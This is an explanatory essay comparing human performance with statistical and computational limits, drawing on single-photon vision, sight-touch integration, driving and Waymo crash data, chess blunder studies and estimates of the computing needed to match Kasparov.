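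*Direct detection of a single photon by humans* (Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people can see a single photon. The light source produced photons in pairs. A camera detected one of the pair, which confirmed that the other was on its way to the participant's eye. Three men in their twenties sat in the dark for over half an hour to let their eyes adjust. On each trial they heard two sounds and had to say which one had come with a photon. Most trials contained no photon, and only 2,420 of the 30,767 counted as single-photon trials. The men got 51.6 per cent of those right, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

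That sounds feeble, but most of the photons never had a chance of being seen. Tinsley and colleagues estimated that, after losses in the apparatus and the eye, only about 6 per cent produced a signal in the retina. Someone who noticed every one of these signals and guessed the rest of the time would score:

0.06 + 0.94 × 0.5 = 0.53

On that estimate, the three men got about half of the way from guessing to the best score their eyes allowed.

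The result is fragile, however. The men gave only 39 more correct answers than guessing would produce, which on its own narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. No participant did enough trials to reach significance alone, so the researchers pooled all three. The better evidence is that the men were right 60 per cent of the time when they felt most confident. *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways* cites another experiment with a single-photon source, from which researchers concluded that people detected hardly any of the photons. The paper also describes a filter in one of the retina's main pathways that removes almost all single-photon signals. It's still uncertain whether people can see a single photon, though they can certainly see a few.

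### Combining sight and touch

Perception can also come close to a statistical limit. Suppose you judge the height of an object by looking at it and feeling it at the same time. Each sense gives a slightly wrong answer, and the best way to combine them is an average that gives more weight to the more reliable sense. If T is the smallest difference a person can reliably detect with one sense, the best possible threshold with both is:

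1 ÷ T²(both) = 1 ÷ T²(sight) + 1 ÷ T²(touch)

Ernst and Banks (2002) tested four people on a ridge about 55 millimetres high. The participants saw it through 3D glasses and felt it through devices that pushed back against the finger and thumb. They compared two ridges, each presented for one second, and said which was taller. Ernst and Banks made the image less reliable by scattering its dots in depth. They first measured each sense separately, which gave them a prediction for the two together:

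| | Clear image | Noisiest image |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold by sight alone | 2.2 mm | 11 mm |
| Threshold by touch alone | 4.7 mm | 4.7 mm |
| Best possible threshold with both | 2.0 mm | 4.3 mm |
| Best weight for sight | 82% | 15% |

People's thresholds were close to the best possible ones. To find out how much people relied on each sense, Ernst and Banks secretly made the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 millimetres on some trials, and nobody noticed. The weights people gave to sight and touch were also close to the prediction, even though the noise changed at random from trial to trial.

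This is impressive, but "optimal" here means only that the participants wasted little of the information their senses gave them. That information was itself poor, and anyone with a ruler could do better than 2 millimetres. The task optimum for measuring a ridge is therefore far better than the best estimate possible from combining two noisy impressions of it.

### How far the optimality goes

After results like these, many researchers began to describe human perception in general as close to optimal. Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, collected the evidence against this and found failures in eight kinds of task. People misjudge how confident they should be, trade speed against accuracy badly, and let one answer influence the next. They don't always combine sight and touch optimally either. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* lists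 several experiments in which people relied too much on one source of information.

Rahnev and Denison also reanalysed an experiment in which 17 people judged whether a pattern was tilted clockwise or anticlockwise. Each person did four sessions of 480 trials. In 57 of the 68 sessions, the person significantly favoured one answer, although people in such experiments look nearly unbiased when averaged over a group.

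In 480 trials, choosing one answer about 55 per cent of the time is enough to count as a statistically significant bias. On the standard model of these decisions, somebody who would otherwise get 75 per cent right loses only about 0.2 percentage points with that bias. Some of the biases were presumably larger, but we can't tell from the number of biased sessions whether people did the task badly.

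People also decide poorly when there are more than two possible answers. Yeon and Rahnev (2020) tested this in four experiments in *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives* and concluded that most of the information in the senses never reaches the decision. This matters more than a slight preference for clockwise, because people rarely choose between just two things outside the laboratory.

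Rahnev and Denison think whether people are optimal is a bad question, because the answer depends on what the researcher assumes about the noise in the senses, the person's expectations and how bad each mistake is. So they don't want to relabel people as suboptimal either. For example, someone who feels that reporting a light that wasn't there is a kind of lying will say "no" too often by the experimenter's standard, but not by their own.

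In a published reply, *Credo for optimality*, Stocker agreed that the label is of little use for comparing models but argued that the assumption has been too productive to give up. When people deviate from the optimum, he would look for a limit that the model has left out. For instance, the visual system has limited resources and might devote them to the most common angles. When this was added to a model, some apparently irrational errors in judging angles turned out to be optimal. One could rescue any theory by adding limits, but Stocker replies that the new model also predicted a relationship between people's biases and their ability to tell similar things apart, which his group then confirmed. In another reply, Christopher Summerfield and Vickie Li suggested that distortions in perception help the brain to code information efficiently.

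The evidence for the emulation explanation is encouraging but patchy. People come close to the optimum on some simple perceptual tasks, but they often ignore basic statistics in judgements such as guessing a stranger's occupation. *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* sets out to explain this contrast. But Yeon and Rahnev's result shows that people can leave most of the available information unused even on a perceptual task.

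### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s Moravec noticed that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. He explained that animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and people find it difficult. How hard a task is for people is therefore a bad guide to how hard it is for machines. The Second Thoughts essay *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* concludes that the better suited people are to a task, the longer AI will take to catch up.

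Another reason is that early robots had too little computing power. Moravec (1998) recounts in *Power and Presence* that research budgets shrank about as fast as computers got cheaper, so most AI programs from 1960 to 1990 ran on about 1 MIPS. He estimates that the retina alone does the work of 1,000 MIPS. A robot of 1985 could therefore have had excellent software and still been nearly blind. The shortage hardly mattered for algebra and logic puzzles, which need very little computing.

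The paradox has since weakened most for perception. Programs now match people on some tests of classifying photographs, and cars drive themselves through busy cities. It has held up better for manual tasks. In 2024 Google DeepMind's table tennis robot beat every beginner it played and 55 per cent of intermediate players, but lost to all the advanced ones. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid for the home, with deliveries due in 2026. 1X planned for staff to operate NEO remotely for chores it had not learned. One likely reason is that the internet is full of text and pictures but has no comparable record of touch, such as how it feels to pick up a wet plate.

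### Why drivers differ

Alexander's own counterexample was driving, a natural task at which people still vary widely. If everyone drove about equally well, self-driving cars should have gone quite suddenly from worse than everyone to better than everyone. In 2017 he had the impression that they had stalled somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best.

Driving is less natural than it looks, because a car travels much farther than a runner before the person can react. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, a runner at 5 metres a second covers 7.5 metres, and a driver at 30 metres a second covers 45. Even so, ordinary people drive very well. In the United States in 2023, 1.26 people died for every 100 million miles driven. At 13,500 miles a year, that is one death in about 5,900 years of driving.

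Drivers certainly differ in how often they crash, but much of the difference isn't in what they are capable of. About 30 per cent of US road deaths in 2023 happened in crashes involving a drunk driver. The US road safety agency investigated several thousand crashes from 2005 to 2007 and looked for the last failure before each one. Where that failure was the driver's, it broke down like this:

| Driver's failure | Share | Examples |
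|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 41% | Inattention, distraction, not looking properly |
| Decision | 33% | Driving too fast, misjudging a gap |
| Performance | 11% | Overcorrecting, poor steering |
| Non-performance | 7% | Falling asleep |
| Other | 8% | |

Only the third row is clearly about skill at controlling a car. Some recognition and decision errors also come from inexperience, and teenagers have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers. But many of the other errors are lapses or bad choices by people who know how to drive. In 2016, Thomas Dingus and colleagues analysed recordings of more than 3,500 drivers and found that the drivers were doing something distracting about half the time.

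Alexander's counterexample is therefore weaker than he thought. The emulation explanation predicts that people should be similarly competent at natural tasks, but not that they will all drive sober and pay attention to the road.

### Self-driving cars and the choice of human

Self-driving cars have also improved since 2017. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compared its crash rates over 56.7 million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury, though such crashes were so rare that the true reduction could be anywhere from 39 to 99 per cent. They had 96 per cent fewer injury-causing collisions with other vehicles at intersections.

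These are the company's own figures, but insurance claims show a similar reduction. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than expected for human drivers. The reduction was still 90 per cent when compared with people driving recent cars, many of which had automatic braking and similar aids.

Both comparisons are with the full range of human drivers, including those who are drunk, exhausted or seventeen years old. That is the right group for deciding whether replacing human drivers would save lives, but not for deciding whether the software drives better than a person can. To test that, Waymo's researchers built a model of a driver who is never impaired and always watching the road, and in 2022 they put it into simulations of real fatal crashes that someone else had started. The model avoided 62.5 per cent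 of the crashes and Waymo's software avoided 75 per cent, a much smaller advantage than the crash statistics would suggest. No person drove in this test, and attentive people don't all react alike.

| Level | Detecting a single photon | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary performance | Unknown without training | 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles |
| Own best | 51.6% right, averaged over three trained men | Perhaps 62.5% of crashes started by others avoided, if always attentive |
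| Demonstrated ceiling | The same 51.6%, or 60% when confident | At least 25 years without an avoidable crash, for thousands of UPS drivers |
| Hardware capacity | About 10^15 operations a second | About 10^15 operations a second |
| Task optimum | About 53% right, given the losses | No avoidable crashes |

We can learn almost nothing about fatal crashes from Waymo's 56.7 million miles, because at the human rate that distance would bring fewer than one death. A company would need about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. The data also don't cover icy roads, where Alexander had suggested people would keep their advantage. Waymo's miles came mostly from warm cities that it had mapped in detail.

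## Chess mistakes

In some chess positions, a computer can determine which moves are right, so researchers can check millions of human decisions against the correct answer. Few other difficult tasks allow this. For example, nobody can say exactly what a driver should have done at each moment before a crash.

### Engines and tablebases

Most studies of chess errors use a chess engine, a program that now plays far better than any human. The engine looks ahead from a position and gives each legal move a value, measured in pawns. If the best move is worth +0.48 and the player chooses one worth −0.27, the error is 0.75 pawns.

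This works for any position, but the values are only estimates. An engine can rate one move above another when both lead to a draw, so a player who picks the lower-rated move has lost nothing. Different engines choose the same best move in only 70-odd per cent of positions from human games, according to the computer scientist Kenneth Regan in *When Data Serves Turkey* (2016).

A tablebase gives the correct result for every position with only a few pieces. Its builders start from positions where the game is over, such as checkmates, and work backwards. A position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a won one. The remaining positions are draws. The results are certain, but the tables grow very quickly as pieces are added. A game starts with 32 pieces, and a table for just seven, counting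 kings and pawns, takes up more than 100 terabytes. Only tablebases give the task optimum, and they cover only the last stage of the game.

### Twenty-five million endgame moves

*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2017) used a six-piece tablebase to check moves from two collections of games. One contained about 200 million amateur games from the Free Internet Chess Server, and the other contained about a million games played by the world's strongest players in international tournaments. The study concentrated on amateur games that gave each player three minutes for the whole game. This left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by tournament players, all with six pieces or fewer on the board.

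A move counted as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. The analysis excluded positions where no blunder was possible, including every position that was already lost.

Their main measure of difficulty, blunder potential, is the share of legal moves that are blunders. If 15 of 20 legal moves are blunders, the blunder potential is 0.75, and someone who moved at random would go wrong three times in four. People do much better than that. A simple formula roughly fits their results, where p is the blunder potential and c is how many times likelier a player is to choose any given sound move than any given blunder:

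blunder rate = p ÷ (c − (c − 1) × p)

The best fit for c was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players, which gives these rates:

| Blunder potential | Amateurs | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 38% | 8% |

In both groups, players with higher ratings blundered less, but difficulty had a larger effect. Among the amateurs, raising the blunder potential by 0.2 affected the blunder rate more than a 600-point difference in rating did. A player with a 600-point advantage should score about 0.97 points a game. Even players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often at a potential of 0.9 than amateurs rated 1200 did at 0.3.

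Amateurs blundered at a steady rate as long as they had more than about ten seconds left for the rest of the game. At ten seconds the rate was between 5 and 7.5 per cent, with stronger players blundering less often. In the final moments it rose to about 11 per cent for players of all ratings.

Players blundered on 4 per cent of the moves they made almost instantly and on more than 8 per cent of those that took over three seconds. This is presumably because players stop to think when a position is hard, and a few extra seconds don't make up for the difficulty.

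Anderson and colleagues also trained a program to predict blunders, using 600,000 amateur decisions of which half were blunders.

| Information given to the program | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 50% |
| Time left | 53% |
| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| Blunder potential | 73% |
| All measures of difficulty | 75% |
| Difficulty, ratings and time | 75% |

In a similar quiz, 720 visitors to chess forums saw two positions and had to say in which one the player had blundered. They were right 69 per cent of the time, and the program was right 79 per cent of the time. The comparison somewhat favoured the program, because it used the blunder potential, which is calculated from the same tablebase that identifies the blunders.

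Skill still matters. When the researchers compared players in exactly the same position, ratings alone predicted 62 per cent of outcomes correctly. Small differences in skill also add up over a game. A player who blunders in 5 per cent of decisions has a 36 per cent chance of making twenty decisions without a blunder, but at 7.5 per cent the chance falls to 21 per cent. The comparison between skill and blunder potential also depends on how much each varies. Blunder potential ranged from near 0 to near 1, while most of the amateurs had ratings between 1200 and 1800.

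In several of the most common positions, stronger amateurs blundered more often than weaker ones. In the examples Anderson and colleagues examined, the player to move had a forced win and could not lose, so giving up the win wasn't part of a deeper plan. The pattern also remained among slower moves made with enough time on the clock, so the stronger players weren't simply moving too fast. Anderson and colleagues compare this to children who say "spoke", then switch to "speaked" when they learn the rule for past tenses. Stronger players may likewise have learned a rule that usually works and applied it to an exception, in which case concentrating harder might not help them.

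### The size of errors at each rating

Engines can measure smaller mistakes in the earlier parts of the game, which tablebases don't cover. In *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, Regan, Macieja and Haworth estimated how much players of each rating lose per move, by an engine's evaluation. They fitted a model of move choice to games at each rating, then calculated how much such players would lose on one fixed set of positions, because stronger and weaker players reach different positions in their own games. They gave errors less weight when one side was already well ahead.

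| Elo rating | Average error per move, in pawns |
|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.057 |
| 2600 | 0.062 |
| 2500 | 0.069 |
| 2400 | 0.075 |
| 2300 | 0.084 |
| 2200 | 0.088 |

Over forty moves, a player rated 2700 makes mistakes worth about 2.3 pawns in total, and a player rated 2200 makes mistakes worth about 3.5. Losing a third less is enough for the stronger player to score about 0.95 points a game against the weaker one.

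The figures lie close to a straight line:

rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error

A player with no errors would therefore have a rating of 3571, which Regan and colleagues thought reasonable. A player rated 2800 who drew one game in fifty against a perfect opponent and lost the rest would average 0.01 points a game, which corresponds to a gap of about 800 rating points.

However, the estimated rating of perfect play depends heavily on the method. In 2016 Regan analysed 2.9 million positions with two newer engines, and average error again fell in an almost perfectly straight line as rating rose. This time the line put perfect play at 3200 at most, although both engines had published ratings above 3300. Giving less weight to errors in one-sided positions raised the estimate to nearly 3400. Zero error on this scale means always agreeing with the engine, which isn't the same as playing perfectly.

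Some apparent human weaknesses may also come from the way engines evaluate positions. In *A Chess Firewall at Zero?*, Regan reported that elite players made six times as many large errors when an engine's evaluation put them slightly behind as when it put them slightly ahead. He suspected that the way engines evaluate positions that end in repeated moves explained this more than psychology did. Errors measured by engines are useful for ranking players but poor for estimating how far the best players are from perfect play.

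The same people can also appear to play at very different levels. In his *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (2012), Regan converted average errors into ratings for particular events. In the world championship match that began in 1984, Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov together performed at 2588 in the first nine games, 3002 in the next twenty and 2771 in the last nineteen. Their official ratings averaged 2710. Some of this variation must reflect the kind of games they played rather than their form. The middle twenty were mostly short draws, averaging about 41 analysed moves, compared with 65 in the first nine, and a short, quiet game gives players fewer chances to make mistakes.

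### What champions miss

Some chess mistakes come from a lack of knowledge, and others are lapses. *Errare humanum est* (Gobet, 2018) gives examples of both. Weak players often don't know the standard openings, tactics or endgames. Tigran Petrosian, a future world champion, had a lapse in 1956, when he was in a winning position against David Bronstein and didn't notice that Bronstein could take his queen.

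Other cases are harder to classify. In the first game of the 2010 world championship, Viswanathan Anand could not remember the order of some moves he had prepared, and lost. Gobet lists this as insufficient knowledge, but Anand had learned the moves and couldn't recall them.

The most famous lapse came in November 2006, when Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, played Black against the program Deep Fritz in Bonn. The game would have been a draw with correct play, and ChessBase's *Man vs machine shocker* (2006) reports that he had half an hour left. After a few minutes' thought, he offered to exchange queens, overlooking a threat of checkmate in one move, which beginners learn to look for. Deep Fritz moved its queen, protected by a knight, next to his king, which could neither take the queen nor escape.

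Kramnik described "some kind of blackout" in ChessBase's *How could Kramnik overlook the mate?* (2006). He said he wasn't tired and had been rechecking the same line of play for several moves. The trainer Alexander Roshal suggested that Kramnik missed the mate because the knight stood on f8, at the edge of the board, where a knight very rarely supports this kind of checkmate. Roshal believed Kramnik would have seen the threat immediately if the knight had been on a more common square. A grandmaster commenting on the game also missed the threat.

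This explanation came after the event, but it's plausible, and psychologists could test it by showing grandmasters the same threat with the knight on different squares. Another possibility is that Kramnik carried an old judgement of the position into a new one, a kind of error Gobet describes. He had begun calculating this line five moves earlier, and the knight reached f8 only on the move before his blunder.

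Ding Liren lost the world title in December 2024 because of a mistake in the last of fourteen games. FIDE (2024), the international chess federation, put both players' accuracy at nearly 100 per cent after the opening. Ding was a pawn down but heading for a draw when he offered to exchange rooks on move 55. According to The Spectator's *The new world champion* (2025), the exchange would have been harmless if his bishop had not been stuck in the corner. Because it was, his opponent, Gukesh Dommaraju, could force an exchange of bishops as well, leaving only kings and pawns. With an extra pawn, Gukesh then had a win that both players would have considered trivial.

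Ding therefore knew enough to see that the final position was lost, but didn't notice that his move led to it. Gukesh almost missed the mistake too. According to Firstpost's *D Gukesh on realising Ding Liren's blunder in Game 14* (2024), he nearly moved his rook elsewhere instead of taking Ding's.

Both standards for judging moves apply to this game. Once the rooks are gone, seven pieces remain, so a tablebase can confirm that Black wins. Before the mistake there were nine pieces on the board, so the judgement that Ding's position was a draw relies on engines and expert analysis.

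### Time pressure, tiredness and air quality

Ding had spent hours defending a difficult position, and in *WCC 2024 Round 14* (2024) the chess site Lichess blamed his blunder on the tension. Three games earlier, he had lost a piece to a simple combination with only seven minutes left, FIDE reported. It is harder to show how much conditions matter in general than to find such reasons after a blunder.

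The best evidence on chess mistakes is that strong players make more of them when they have less time. The psychologists Chabris and Hearst, whose results Gobet gives in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, counted errors of about 1.5 pawns or more by the same top grandmasters at different speeds. The grandmasters made 5.02 such errors per 1,000 moves with about three minutes a move, and 6.85 in rapid games, with less than 30 seconds a move. Regan and colleagues found a similar effect within long games. Tournament players often have to complete forty moves by a set time, and their average error rises sharply as move 40 approaches, then drops back just after it, when they have more time again.

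There is less evidence about tiredness. Gobet considers it an obvious cause of mistakes and recalls a coach who brought his team bananas and chocolate after four hours of play, but he gives no measurements.

Künn, Palacios and Pestel (2023) found in *Indoor Air Quality and Strategic Decision Making* that chess players make more mistakes when the air is dirtier. They put sensors in the playing hall at three German tournaments and used an engine to check 30,000 moves by 121 players. Each tournament had seven rounds over eight weeks, so they could compare the same people in the same room on cleaner and dirtier days. An extra 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre raised the chance of a significant error by 2.1 percentage points, from an average of about 8 per cent. MIT's *How Indoor Air Quality Impacts Decision Making* adds that the errors were 10.8 per cent larger.

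Künn and colleagues still found the effect of pollution after allowing for weather and for traffic, which might have both raised pollution and stressed the players. They found a similar effect in Germany's top league. The effect was strongest just before move 40. The players can't have known less about chess on the polluted days, so this is a difference between a person's ordinary performance and their own best.

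| Level | Chess |
|---|---|
| Ordinary performance | Amateurs blunder in 5 to 7.5% of six-piece decisions with ten seconds left |
| Own best | Unknown for the amateurs; top grandmasters make 5.02 large errors per 1,000 moves in slow games |
| Demonstrated ceiling | An Elo rating of 2882, Magnus Carlsen's highest |
| Hardware capacity | About 10^15 operations a second |
| Task optimum | No blunders, which only a tablebase can confirm |

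### How strong players look ahead

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking three moves ahead for each side means considering 35^6, or about 1.8 billion, sequences. A moderately skilled player considers about four moves a minute when analysing, so people have to ignore almost all of these sequences.

Chess players usually start with a move that looks promising, perhaps because it attacks an undefended piece. They imagine the opponent's most likely reply, then their own next move, and so on until they reach a position they can judge. Then they go back and try a different reply or a different first move. They follow only one line at a time and often return to one to check it, as Kramnik did.

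In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that world-class players focused on good moves much sooner than weaker experts, but did not consider many more moves. He wrote that Max Euwe, a former world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. Skilled players could also reproduce a position almost perfectly after a brief look. William Chase and Herbert Simon proposed that experts recognise familiar groups of pieces, which bring moves to mind. Experts repeat this recognition in each position they imagine.

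Gobet built a computer model of this process, called SEARCH. With 150,000 stored patterns, roughly a grandmaster's level, it got 85 per cent of its candidate moves from patterns and the rest from general rules of thumb. The model shows how a player could choose moves, but it doesn't measure how people do.

Chabris and Hearst found that grandmasters blundered more when they had less time to calculate, and concluded that calculation matters more than Chase and Simon had claimed. Gobet drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. Players had less than a sixth of the time but made only 36 per cent more blunders, and he thought the increase would have been larger if calculation were the key to their skill. The data can't settle the dispute, because neither side had predicted how large the increase should be. The count also left out small errors, which Gobet thought decide more games at the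 top than large ones do.

Both sides agree that players need recognition as well as calculation. Combining them lets people play expert chess with a brain that handles one deliberate task at a time, but it also creates blind spots. A player may never examine a threat if no familiar pattern draws attention to it. Petrosian was convinced that a strong master who doesn't see such a threat at once will not find it in half an hour of analysis.

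Working memory can also fail during a long calculation. The psychologist Pertti Saariluoma gave players problems that they could solve only by combining two ideas in quick succession, and most of their errors came at the move that linked the two. But he concluded that overloaded memory explained only some of the mistakes.

### Learning from weak players

If many mistakes are lapses or individual blind spots, combining the choices of many players should remove some of them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with language models trained only on written records of online chess games, without a board or the rules. The models learned to predict the next character in the record, and so the next move a human would make. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500.

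The first model reached a rating of about 1450 and the second about 1500. The first was about 450 points above the best players it had learned from, which should earn it about 0.93 points a game against them, so it would easily beat them. The third model did not surpass the players it had learned from.

The improvement depended on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, a model picks each move as often as it expects people to play it. Near zero, it almost always picks the most common move, which works like a vote. Suppose 100 players face the same position and 40 of them find the best move:

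| Move | Votes if mistakes are scattered | Votes if players share a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Best move | 40 | 40 |
| Mistake A | 12 | 52 |
| Mistakes B, C, D and E | 12 each | 2 each |

At a temperature of 1, a model plays the best move 40 per cent of the time in both cases. Near zero, it always plays the most common move, which is the best move in the first case, even though most players got it wrong, and mistake A in the second. Like voting, a low temperature removes mistakes that differ from person to person but makes shared mistakes more frequent.

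The results broadly fit this explanation. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature of the first model, its moves improved greatly in a few positions rather than slightly in all of them, as one would expect if it was avoiding occasional blunders. They also found that players' choices varied less in the group rated up to 1500 than in the weaker groups, and suggested that this was why the third model did not improve. With only three models, that explanation is still tentative. After about move 16, nearly every position is unique, so for most of the game the model has to generalise from similar positions rather than take a literal vote.

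The experiment shows that a large group of weak players can collectively know more about chess than any of its members shows in play, but not that each player had the better move in mind. In the example, all 100 players might find the best move 40 per cent of the time and otherwise miss it through lapses, or 40 of them might always find it while the other 60 don't know it. The game records would look the same, and Zhang and colleagues proved that voting can help both when one player makes random mistakes and when different players are good at different things. Researchers would have to give the same people the same positions repeatedly to tell the two explanations apart.

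Even the combined knowledge of these players was limited. A rating of 1500 is still an amateur's, so mistakes that a vote would remove can't explain most of the gap between that rating and a champion's. Zhang and colleagues report no evidence that the model devised solutions beyond those of a human expert, only that it removed errors.

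## How much computing it takes to match a chess champion

Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 let Moravec compare a champion's brain with a machine on the same task. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, mostly on chips that could do nothing but chess. Programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so he converted its speed like this:

200 million positions × 16,000 instructions ≈ 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, or 3 million MIPS

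Hans Moravec scaled up from the retina to estimate the whole brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS. Kasparov and Deep Blue were about equally strong, so Kasparov seemed to play as well as a program using a thirtieth of that power.

Moravec took this as support for his brain estimate. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, and he added "(but hardly anyone else)" in a caption in his book *Robot* (Moravec, 1998). The argument was weak because he had no independent way to measure how efficiently anyone uses their brain for chess. If a machine had needed 300 million MIPS to match Kasparov, that would have been some evidence that 100 million was too low for a brain, but any smaller requirement fits the estimate as long as the resulting efficiency sounds reasonable.

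### Slowing down Stockfish

The August 2020 blog post *Measuring hardware overhang* tested how much computing a better program would need. A hardware overhang exists when computers are powerful enough for a task but nobody has yet written a good enough program for it. The experiment used Stockfish 8, a 2016 chess engine that did not yet use a neural network.

One experiment ran 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8, slower versions of itself and a series of older engines, whose known ratings fixed the scale. The slower versions were limited in how many positions they could examine, which has much the same effect as running the program on an older computer. Old benchmark results were used to convert each speed to MIPS, with an estimated error of perhaps 20 per cent. Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3400 on 2019 hardware. Its rating fell to 2850, Kasparov's level, at 68 MIPS, slightly less than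 the 70 MIPS of a 486 home computer from 1994.

With this figure, Moravec's sum becomes:

68 ÷ 100,000,000 ≈ 7 × 10^−7

That is 7 parts in 10 million, or 1 in 1.5 million, instead of 1 in 30. With this change, chess no longer supports Moravec's retina calculation, though the calculation may still be right. If Kasparov's efficiency were 1/30, his whole brain would have the power of 30 × 68, or about 2,000 MIPS, which is only twice what Moravec allowed for a single retina. Keeping the figure of 100 million MIPS requires an efficiency of 7 in 10 million, which nobody had a reason to expect in advance.

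The author repeated the work in 2021 in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, this time starting from a public rating list. On that list, Stockfish 8 was rated 3302 when it could examine about 17.5 million positions a move. The author played it against a copy with half the thinking time, then kept halving the time.

| Positions examined per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 17,476,000 | 3302 |
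| 8,738,000 | 3288 |
| 1,092,000 | 3205 |
| 137,000 | 2977 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
| 17,000 | 2439 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

The first halving lowered the rating by 14 points and the last by 335, so the same proportional change in computing does not always have the same effect on skill. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) did find an average across the history of chess programs, with a tenfold increase in computing associated with 242 extra points.

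Stockfish reaches Kasparov's level when it examines roughly 80,000 positions a move. The test allowed 22.5 seconds a move, which works out to about 3,600 positions a second. At Moravec's 16,000 instructions per position, that requires just under 60 MIPS, close to the original estimate of 68 MIPS. The author nevertheless moved the date when a home computer could match Kasparov from 1994 to 1997, after concluding that MIPS are a poor guide to how fast a processor runs Stockfish. The speeds listed in the same post suggest an earlier date, since a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 could examine 6,200 positions a second.

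The ratings are less certain than the speeds because they come from games between programs. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a 2021 post, notes that testing Stockfish against its own older versions inflates the rating differences. If this also applies to slowed versions, they were stronger than the table suggests. Kasparov also had about three minutes a move in 1997, eight times as long as the program had here. Corrections like these could change the figure of 68 by a factor of ten, but Deep Blue's figure is 44,000 times larger.

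Better programming explains only part of that difference. Deep Blue relied on brute speed, and Stockfish 8 needed only 100 to 1,000 times less computing than the home-computer programs of Deep Blue's time. Those programs reached Kasparov's level on ordinary hardware in about 2006.

### Choosing a move without search

Even the slowed Stockfish examines tens of thousands of positions before each move, far more than any person could. Some neural networks choose moves without searching future positions, which is closer to how a grandmaster forms a first impression.

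Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict how Stockfish 16 would score each legal move. It plays by scoring each move once and picking the best. Its rating was 2895 against people in blitz games (fast games of a few minutes) on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. To explain the gap, the researchers suggest that people resign lost positions while programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more effectively. The network also tended to stop making progress when it was winning easily, so in those positions the researchers let Stockfish choose among the network's top moves.

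Later networks are much cheaper to run. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, built one that reads the board once and names a move directly. They compared it with the 2024 network on a scale tied to the latter's 2299. If we allow five seconds a move, a typical blitz pace, and take Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, the networks compare with the other machines as follows:

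| Machine | Computing per second | Share of the brain estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | 3 million MIPS | 1 in 30 (Moravec's estimate) |
| Stockfish 8, slowed | 68 MIPS | 1 in 1.5 million (Moravec's estimate) |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network: 427 billion FLOP a move | 85 billion FLOP/s | 1 in 12,000 (Carlsmith's estimate) |
| Monroe and colleagues' network: 7.6 billion FLOP a move | 1.5 billion FLOP/s | 1 in 660,000 (Carlsmith's estimate) |

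The second network is rated 2374, slightly higher than the first on their common scale, but Monroe and colleagues report no games against people. A much smaller network, with 6 million parameters, reached 2105 using 214 million FLOP a move in Monroe and Chalmers (2024), *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*.

These networks don't yet match Kasparov, although researchers often describe them as playing at grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" because they think it goes beyond the evidence. Ratings on chess sites are much higher than tournament ratings, and nobody has tested the networks at the slow pace of championship games. Apart from online blitz, the only reported games against a person are five against a player rated 2100.

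The networks can also miss very simple moves. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a position in which White can checkmate with the queen in one move. The network gave that move a probability of 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. The researchers traced the error to a part of the calculation that gave too much weight to defence.

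Search catches many such mistakes. The engine in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) had a rating of 1658 when it played its network's first choice, but 3251 when it ran 100,000 searches a move, which took under five seconds on a gaming graphics card. So the computing needed for a given strength depends on how the program divides it between judging positions and looking ahead.

### What the fraction measures

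The fraction fell from 1 in 30 to 1 in 1.5 million between 1997 and 2020 because the second comparison used a far more efficient program, not because Kasparov's brain became less efficient. The programs differed partly because Deep Blue relied on brute speed and partly because programmers later found better ways to play chess. The fraction will fall again if they find still better ones. By April 2026 Stockfish's rating had reached 3652, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). Its newer versions might need less than 68 MIPS to match Kasparov, although the person who ran the 2020 experiment expected little further improvement on very slow machines.

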